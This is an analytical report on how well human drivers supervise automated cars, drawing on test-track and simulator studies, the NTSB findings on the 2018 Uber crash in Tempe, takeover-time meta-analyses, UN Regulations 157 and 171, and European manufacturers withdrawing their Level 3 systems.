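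In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 participants that they would ride in a self-driving car and should supervise it, but didn't remind them to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, once for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the lead vehicle swerved. Only one participant steered before the car braked by itself.

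In the other two experiments, the researchers added reminders for anyone who looked away too long, and the car no longer braked for the object. The 16 participants in the second experiment read a short manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. The 60 in the third attended a half-hour class that included videos and explained that the car does not detect objects on the road, so the driver has to brake or steer around them. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

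| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class with videos | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Class with videos | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders did get people to watch the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, these 76 drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. All five who crashed in the second experiment were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the group that had to hold the wheel, seven of the nine who crashed were holding it.

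A recent surprise did not prevent collisions either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and six of the 16 drivers let it drift. Five of the 16 later hit the bag.

Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers to find where the delay arose. The drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, reach for the wheel, steer and brake, and some never touched the wheel. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, and 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected it to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

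The finding about trust needs some caution, because the researchers asked drivers about it after the event. A driver who has just hit an inflatable car has an obvious reason to say that he trusted the automation. The drivers' late reactions are better evidence, because they do not depend on what the drivers said afterwards.

Looking away still mattered. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed took their eyes off the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. Another analysis of the same drives, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, found low visual attention in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Trust may well make people both look less and wait longer, and reminders only address how much they look.

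The estimated effect of holding the wheel is imprecise. With 30 drivers in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 more. The experiment gives no reason to rely on a hands-on rule, but it does not rule out a useful benefit.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* supports this with a simulator experiment comparing how drivers responded to events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Under hands-off automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than when they drove themselves. In manual driving, most had started to respond before the hazard fully developed. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at the hazard. An effect appeared in only one version of one event, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance.

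Victor and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked realism. A safety driver was on board, there was no surrounding traffic, and the inflatable car did not look real. Some of the drivers who hit the bag said that a collision in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers on public roads would crash.

The third experiment raises a problem for the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands both the system's capabilities and their own responsibility. The drivers had taken a class on both subjects, but more than a quarter of them still waited for the car to do something it could not do, or reacted too late. A driver can know a limitation well enough to pass a test and still not expect it to matter at that moment, and half an hour of smooth driving seems to be enough to cause this. An evaluator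 who measures a driver's understanding with a questionnaire will probably overestimate the driver's control.

### What drivers learn from weeks of use

Studying how drivers behave once a system is familiar takes longer than a 30-minute drive. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. In the second part of the trial, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to handle electronic devices or take their hands off the wheel than when using it in the first part or when driving manually.

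Ten drivers is a small sample, although comparing each driver with their own earlier behaviour makes it more informative. Owners use these systems for years, but a four-week trial cannot show whether the disengagement levels off, keeps growing or falls after a scare.

Some drivers seem to learn from being caught not paying attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One was not paying attention when the car was new, and the system switched itself off. Another sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel during phone calls, until a beep and a prompt to take over. Both drivers got a warning, but a silent failure gives none, so drivers may learn from it only after a crash.

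Supervision works better when people know where to expect trouble. DeGuzman (2019), at the University of Toronto, trained 16 participants to identify failures that they could predict from the situation. They monitored differently before predictable failures than before unpredictable ones, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. This suggests that training may help with limits a driver can see coming, such as the end of a marked lane. It helps less with an obstacle that the car usually detects but occasionally misses.

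In the Volvo experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object. People can supervise automation, but they may not do it often enough for safety to depend on them.

### When a better car is no safer

Let $f$ be the number of critical failures per kilometre, meaning failures that end in a crash unless the driver intervenes, and let $m$ be the share of them that she misses. The number of crashes per kilometre from this cause is then

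$$c = f \times m$$

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real car.

| System and driver | Critical failures per million km | Share missed | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, alert driver | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Ten times better, equally alert driver | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Ten times better, complacent driver | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| A hundred times better, driver misses everything | 1 | 100% | 1 |

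The tenfold improvement doesn't reduce crashes if the driver's miss rate rises from 5% to 50%. In general, making a system $k$ times more reliable reduces crashes only if the driver's miss rate grows by less than a factor of $k$. A driver who starts by missing 5% of failures can become at most 20 times worse, since she would then miss all of them. Any improvement beyond a factor of 20 therefore reduces crashes even if she stops watching altogether. Smaller improvements can increase crashes, because the car may be reliable enough that she stops paying attention but still fail often enough that she needs to.

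Misses could plausibly rise steeply. Suppose a driver detects 95 of every 100 hazards at the start of a trip and, like the participants in the 40-minute simulation, 30% fewer at the end. She then detects about 66 and misses 34, nearly seven times as many as before. But the argument depends on how $m$ changes with $f$ in real traffic, which no one seems to have measured. In the interviews that Suryana and colleagues analysed, drivers relaxed more with the system they trusted more, which only hints at the connection.

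The formula also shows how reliable a supervised car must be. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish data in which passenger cars travel 39.1 million kilometres for each crash with severe or fatal injuries. If drivers miss 28% of critical failures, as they did on the test track, a supervised car can match that record only if it produces a failure of this severity no more than once in about 11 million kilometres ($39.1 \times 0.28$). Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would meet one in roughly 700 years, so almost no owner would ever see the event she is supposed to watch for.

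This calculation leaves out the crashes that automation prevents by correcting drivers' mistakes, so it does not show that supervised cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones. It does show why drivers can hardly learn from experience on the road to expect such a failure. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers can either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make sure she knows that she is still driving.

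### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, still under development. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, while an employee in the driver's seat monitored it and had to intervene in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

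| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
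| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the system off | Steers left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

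Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

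An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres away, and nothing blocked the view of Herzberg under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That estimate seems cautious, because at 44 mph, with the braking that police measured on that road, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop. The operator would have had the other 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, to react.

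The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber made the two systems compatible after the crash.

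Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to do the work properly. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise, a competitor at the time, used two people.

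Managers could watch video of every operator but rarely did, and then usually after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, which suggests there were more. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

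The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

A vigilance decrement, in which attention fades during a long task, is an unlikely explanation because her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. It is plausible that she became complacent over those trips, but a single case cannot separate complacency from ordinary rule-breaking by someone who did not expect to be caught. The 18 other operators make it harder to treat her as an exception.

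### Do trained, paid monitors do better?

The Tempe operator had far more preparation than any private driver gets, but it did not keep her watching the road. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course practice with motorised dummies as jaywalking pedestrians. She and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers during tests. The NTSB concluded that her experience and her knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

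Direct comparisons between professional and private supervisors of automated cars are lacking. In the Volvo experiments, 27% of the drivers who took a half-hour class crashed, compared with 31% of those who only read the manual. The difference is not meaningful with groups of this size, and such a short class is not equivalent to professional training. The studies of air traffic control and aviation suggest that professionals can become complacent too.

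Unlike a private driver, an employer can limit shifts, put a second person in the car, check the video and dismiss people who watch television. But Uber's limits were generous. It required operators to take a break after four and a half hours of continuous driving, while the performance of participants in the hazard-detection experiment declined measurably within 40 minutes.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sent an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The NTSB said that the second operator and the camera began to address the oversight failures. A second person could also become complacent, especially if each assumes the other is watching, but the camera's alerts do not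 depend on either of them noticing the lapse.

The Tempe crash also comes from a biased sample, because investigators study the failures that operators miss and seldom the ones they catch. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. That record could reflect good software, good operators or both.

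To tell these apart, a company would have to count both the critical failures its operators caught and those they missed. Uber had some of the data. After a takeover, the tablet prompted the operator to mark whether the situation had been critical, and the cameras recorded whether she was watching the road. Regularly comparing the two would have given Uber a rough idea of how much protection its operators provided, well before the system came to depend on one of them.

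## How much time does a driver need to take back control?

Conditional automation (Level 3) relieves the driver of monitoring, which people do badly, so she may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. How much control this leaves her depends on how long she needs to take over, how much warning she gets, and what the car does if she fails to respond.

### From the alert to steady driving

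Suppose a driver is reading messages on her phone when the car detects roadworks it cannot handle and sounds a chime. She has to notice the chime, recognize it as a request to drive, and look up. She puts down the phone and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She also has to work out which lane is closing, how fast the traffic beside her is moving, and whether there is a gap. Then she chooses between braking and changing lanes, and acts. Afterwards she may steer unevenly for a while as she gets used to the car's speed and the feel of the wheel.

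These steps overlap, and the driver's hands may reach the wheel before she understands the situation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which moving the arms could take longer than noticing and processing the request, especially if they had far to go. Her understanding is harder to time, because a camera can record where she looks but not what she has understood.

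Researchers usually define *takeover time* as the interval between a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first intervention. Many count the driver as having intervened once she has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. This measures only when she starts to respond, so a driver who wrenches the wheel after two seconds has a short takeover time even though she may be about to cause a crash.

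The driver therefore needs longer to drive well again than takeover time indicates. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how close the car came to a collision and how hard the driver braked or swerved. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers responded quickly but hazardously when they were under mental strain or had a short *time budget*, the time between the alert and the point where the automation reaches its limit.

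### How long do drivers take?

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The conditions also varied widely. In one study, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave participants a 60-second countdown, and they took about 20 seconds.

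Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time to do it. In a review of 25 studies in Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers with time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors or adjust her seat before she takes the wheel. Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast she can act and how fast she thinks she has to, and a longer time can be a sign of a better takeover.

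Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment, which involved no emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* notes that researchers had focused on urgent situations and neglected more frequent ones, such as a planned motorway exit. According to Eureka magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 travelled at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The slowest driver might have responded much sooner in an emergency, since nothing in the experiment forced drivers to hurry. But designers cannot count on that, because a driver must first recognise the emergency.

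### What slows drivers down

To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, so that everything else stayed the same. They found these average differences:

| Condition | Compared with | Extra takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Visual alert only | Alert with sound or vibration | 1.41 s |
| Long time budget | Short time budget | 1.35 s |
| Device in the hand | No device in the hand | 1.33 s |
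| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
| No takeover request | Takeover request | 0.58 s |
| Unexpected request | Request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s |
| Other traffic | No other traffic | 0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 s |

The figures for alert type, closed eyes, anticipation and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The figure for closed eyes is also weak evidence about real sleep, since few researchers recorded how drowsy their participants were. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts distracting tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. In the 129 studies, tasks that occupied only the ears or mind had no significant effect on takeover time. A handheld phone, by contrast, occupies the eyes and a hand the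 driver needs for steering.

Delays can compound. A statistical model by Zhang and colleagues predicts that a Level 3 driver who hears an urgent alert while looking at a mounted screen on an empty road will need 2.15 seconds to take back control. Holding the device raises the prediction to 2.71 seconds, and having to consider other road users raises it to 2.58. The model multiplies these effects, so the two together raise it to about 3.25 seconds.

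Real drivers may well be slower than these figures suggest. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice makes them faster. By contrast, an owner might get her first urgent request after months of uneventful use. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. But all but five of the studies seem to have used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry because nobody can get hurt. The comparisons are probably more reliable than the absolute times.

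Zhang and colleagues conclude that new kinds of alert would help little, provided the car does not rely on a visual signal alone. They favor instead preparing and training drivers, keeping phones out of drivers' hands where urgent takeovers can occur, and using longer-range sensors to give drivers more time.

### Why the average misleads

About half of all drivers are slower than the typical driver, so a car that allows only the average takeover time will leave many of them without enough. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) therefore urges designers to consider the whole range of takeover times. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that the meta-analysis used averages, that individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers.

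Two groups of drivers can have the same average takeover time and still need very different time budgets. Suppose both groups average 3 seconds and their takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, as human response times usually do. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the times vary, is 1.5 seconds for the uniform group and 3 seconds for the varied group.

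| Time budget | Too slow in the uniform group | Too slow in the varied group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 34% |
| 5 s | 9% | 15% |
| 7 s | 2% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 3% |

With a 10-second budget, the varied group fails almost twelve times as often. Eriksson and Stanton found that a secondary task made drivers' responses both slower and more variable, so a manufacturer that tested only attentive drivers would underestimate both the average response time and the share of very slow responses.

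If 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day and drivers fail to respond in time to 0.3% of them, there will be roughly 300 failures every day. No practical time budget will eliminate these failures, so the car needs a safe way to deal with them.

A second also covers more road at higher speed. A car travels 16.7 metres per second at 60 km/h and 36.1 metres per second at 130 km/h:

| Takeover time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
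|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s (fastest driver in the 2017 experiment) | 32 m | 69 m |
| 2.72 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest driver in the 2017 experiment) | 428 m | 928 m |

Earlier reviews disagree somewhat about how much time is enough. One found that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, while another considered 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any general figure, because one cannot tell from averages how likely a crash is.

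### The rules for Level 3 lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on certain roads until they prompt the driver to take back control. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The original version entered into force in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

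The driver can activate the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing directions. The weather and road must be suitable, and the system must have passed its self-checks. She must be in her seat, belted, and available to drive. If she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must signal her to take over.

The car checks whether the driver is available through signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head movements, or use of the controls. It treats her as available only if at least two of these signs have each confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it must warn her at once and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issue a takeover request. It then waits at least another 10 seconds before it begins to stop. In the slowest case, about 55 seconds could pass between the last sign of an available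 driver and the start of the stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost two kilometres in that time, which is acceptable only because the system is still driving.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request to take over early enough that it can still stop beforehand if the driver does not take over. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds the car must escalate the warning and, if it is still moving, include a signal the driver can feel. The car must immediately stop films and games on its own screens, but it cannot stop them on the driver's phone.

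The system keeps driving during the handover. If the driver touches the brake, the car slows, but the system does not switch off unless she is also holding the wheel, so a startled driver who stamps on the pedal does not leave the car unsteered. She can also take over by gripping the wheel in response to the request, if the car confirms that she is attentive. The car may judge this from her gaze or head position, although Victor and colleagues' test-track study showed that people can look straight at an obstacle without acting. If her input would cause an imminent collision, the car may weaken or suppress it.

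The regulation allows a corrective steering function to stay on after the handover and fade out gradually while the driver gets used to steering. But the car must not switch automatically to continuous Level 2 assistance, which could leave her unsure what the car was still doing.

If she has not responded, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin 10 seconds after the request at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². From a speed $v$ in metres per second, with constant braking $a$ and a 10-second wait, the distance from the request to the standstill is

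$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that holds its speed for 10 seconds while waiting for the driver, then brakes at the full 4 m/s², stops after about 201 metres and 14 seconds from 60 km/h, and after about 524 metres and 19 seconds from 130 km/h. Gentler braking would take more road. The slowest driver in the 2017 experiment took 25.7 seconds, by which time the car would already have stopped.

The rules are also still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems.

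### When is it dangerous to stop?

A stationary car is predictable, but on a motorway it is also an obstacle. In a traffic jam, the drivers behind are moving slowly and are probably ready to brake. On an open road, a driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. At 60 km/h, she needs about 45 metres. A car that stops in its lane just past a bend or the crest of a hill may not be visible from 147 metres, and fog or darkness reduces visibility further.

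The regulation therefore permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk, such as the hard shoulder or a refuge area. Except in urgent cases, it must wait at least 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre before changing lanes, and it must take account of vehicles approaching from behind.

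This reduces the danger but does not remove it. The car may stop in its own lane if there is no hard shoulder, the next lane is full, or the failure that triggered the manoeuvre has disabled the sensors needed to change lanes. A system designed for lower speeds does not have to be able to change lanes at all, which is reasonable in a queue, but less so if the queue clears before the car stops.

Stopping also gives the driver a new task. The system switches off after the stop, and the car will not move again without manual input. A driver who has just woken up in a live lane has to assess the fast traffic behind her and accelerate into it. If she cannot, she has to decide whether it is safer to stay in the car or get out.

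### Is the driver worth asking?

The best argument for Level 3 is that it gives the driver a job with clear limits. At Level 2, she has to notice for herself that the automation has failed, perhaps within a second or two. A system approved under the UN regulation must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane by itself, make emergency manoeuvres, and keep driving while she prepares to take over. The manufacturer must also provide a way to stop the car if she does not respond. This is stricter than SAE International's definition of Level 3, which only requires a person who is ready to take over.

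This also helps with the tracing condition, because a buyer can more easily understand "drive when the car asks you to" than a list of obstacles the car sometimes misses. The manufacturer has to declare which situations will trigger a request.

The argument for skipping Level 3 is that it lets drivers disengage, then relies on them to take over when conditions have worsened. A driver may have been reading for an hour, and like the control room operators Lisanne Bainbridge described, she gets less practice the more she uses the system. Severe failures are the hardest case, because the car may no longer be able to meet the safety requirements while she takes over.

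Critics can also use the minimal risk manoeuvre to argue against Level 3. If a car can always stop safely without a driver, it doesn't need her for safety, and the manufacturer could treat her as a passenger. If it can't, its safety depends on a driver who may be asleep.

This dilemma leaves out the possibility that stopping is fairly safe but a good takeover is safer. Let $q$ be the share of takeover requests that nobody answers in time, $r_s$ the risk of a crash when the car stops itself, and $r_t$ the risk when the driver takes over. The average risk per request is

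$$R = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_t$$

A car that always stopped without asking the driver to take over would have the risk $r_s$, so asking her improves safety only if $r_t$ is smaller than $r_s$. That seems likely if the car would otherwise stop in a fast lane and she has had plenty of time to prepare, but doubtful if a wide hard shoulder is available and she has just woken up. The experiments on takeover time did not measure either risk, so they cannot settle the dispute, though they suggest that a longer warning would help.

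Convenience is another reason to hand control back to the driver. If lane markings disappear, she can continue the journey, whereas a passenger who had to wait on the hard shoulder each time would soon stop using the system. But convenience would also justify letting the car stop first and asking her to drive only once she is fully alert.

### The manufacturers' retreat

By late 2026, the best-known European Level 3 programmes had stalled:

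| System | Where it worked | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Approved German motorway sections, slow traffic, up to 60 km/h | Withdrawn from the 7 Series; development continues |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | In Europe, selected roads, eventually up to 95 km/h; in the US, some highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Paused; successor planned |
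| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive (Level 3 function) | Never reached the market | Shelved |

According to BMW's own overview, cited in Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, the company offered its Level 3 system from 2024 until mid-2026. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that BMW was leaving it out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, also said that not every customer would pay for the additional sensors and safety equipment. He confirmed that work on Level 3 continues and pointed to rapid progress in China, but said the technology's cost and the regulatory conditions were still problems.

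Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its refreshed S-Class. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that buyers in the United States had to pay for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and later declared bankruptcy. A Mercedes spokesman said that the system offered customers too little benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* also reports that Mercedes expects to introduce a new generation within a few years.

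Stellantis said in February 2025 that its system was ready for deployment, but then shelved the Level 3 function. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes this to cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand. It also says that manufacturers face higher testing costs and greater legal risks when the car takes over the driving and some of the responsibility for it.

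These companies' retreat shows that covering the gap is expensive, but it is not evidence that drivers failed to respond, since none of the companies cited unsafe takeovers as a reason. Drive Pilot, for example, has backup steering, brakes, power and some sensors, so that one fault does not leave the car uncontrollable. Such systems would be more useful at higher speeds, but their sensors would need a longer range because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At the same braking force, a car needs 4.7 times as much road to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h.

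Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 for the time being while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis spread. Both companies are now promoting Level 2 systems that work in more places but, unlike Level 3, require the driver to watch the road constantly. BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the Level 3 system's maximum speed. DonanımHaber's *Mercedes'in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor* put the expected price of the package at about €1,450, compared with €6,000 for the Level 3 system.

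## What vehicle design keeps a supervising driver able to intervene?

A driver using BMW's Motorway Assistant can keep her hands in her lap at 130 km/h, but she still has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake and act in time. The car's design partly determines whether she can. The car can monitor her hands and eyes, warn her when her attention drifts, allow automation only on suitable roads, show her what it is doing, or share the steering with her.

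UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets approval requirements for Level 2 systems in countries that apply UN vehicle rules. Its introduction warns that drivers will supervise a system less closely the better it works, and that some drivers may confuse it with full automation. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, rates the safeguards in such systems. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates defects in cars already on the road.

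### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The simplest check is a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. On a straight road, a driver who holds the wheel lightly applies almost no torque, so the car prompts her to nudge it, which she can do while reading her phone.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two month-long studies. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then relied entirely on a torque sensor to judge attention. The researchers counted how often each driver set off the first reminder, the stronger warnings, and the emergency slowdown and lockout. The drivers soon learned to work around the limits. In the other study, all three groups of drivers were more distracted when using Volvo's Pilot Assist. The groups differed somewhat, but the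 researchers could not tell whether software changes explained the differences.

A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect that she is looking at her lap, even if one hand is on the wheel. IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* calls for checking both that the driver's eyes are on the road and that her hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it.

Sunglasses, a hat or a piece of tape can hide the driver's eyes from a camera. A camera that only times each look away from the road also misses a pattern of short glances. If an alarm sounds after five seconds and the timer restarts whenever the driver looks up, she could read for four seconds, glance at the road for one, and repeat this for an hour without setting off the alarm. She would see the road for only 12 seconds in every minute.

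The most serious limit is that a gaze camera cannot detect whether the driver has recognised a danger or is waiting for the car to deal with it. According to the introduction to Regulation 171, monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. Some drivers on the Volvo test track hit the object while looking straight ahead, and a gaze camera would have classed them as attentive.

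### How soon should the car warn her?

The IIHS wants the car to respond quickly and in ways that are hard to ignore. According to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Driver monitoring is essential for partial automation safety* (2025), the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or begin to slow down before 20 seconds. The original version of Regulation 171 requires the first alarm sooner, at five seconds, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*.

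In IIHS's first tests, partial driving automation systems varied widely in how quickly they alerted the driver or braked. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes one system that began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. The hands-on version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist gave two kinds of alert after about six seconds but pulsed the brakes only after about 21. Seven other systems took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert.

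| Rule or system | Time to alert | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, original version (first alarm) | 5 s | 181 m |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist, hands-on (two kinds of alert) | about 6 s | 217 m |
| IIHS criterion (two kinds of alert) | 10 s at most | 361 m |
| Seven other systems (two kinds of alert) | more than 15 s | more than 542 m |

Even the shortest of these times is too long for many emergencies. The drivers on the Volvo test track had about three seconds to avoid the object. An alert can end a long lapse in attention, so the driver is less likely to be looking away when something happens. It does not help with a brief glance away at the wrong moment.

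Shorter limits would produce more alarms when the driver is only checking a mirror or looking over her shoulder. Too many alarms are already a problem on ships. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites ship's officers who use automatic positioning and describe their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something goes wrong, so many alarms sound at once that the officers struggle to get an overview.

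If the driver ignores every warning, Regulation 171 requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop. A car that can carry out lane changes that it proposes or starts itself must also be able to change lanes during such a stop on a motorway. The safe stop provides the fallback for an absent-minded driver that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found missing in the 2016 Tesla crash. It works only if the car detects that the driver is inattentive, so the camera's limits apply here too.

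A *lockout* makes the system unavailable for a time to a driver who repeatedly ignores warnings. It gives her a reason to pay attention, and during the lockout she has to drive, which gets her back in the loop. But only lapses that the sensors detect can trigger it. IIHS (2024), the institute's release announcing the ratings, also criticizes many systems for working when occupants are unbelted or other safety features are switched off, conditions that are much easier to detect than mind-wandering.

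### Keeping the system where it works

At Level 2, SAE International leaves it to the driver to decide whether the conditions suit the system. Regulation 171 requires the car to do some of this work. The system must aim to detect when it has reached the limits of its design, stop assisting in a controllable way, and tell the driver at once. If it detects that a limit is approaching, it must tell the driver early enough to prepare.

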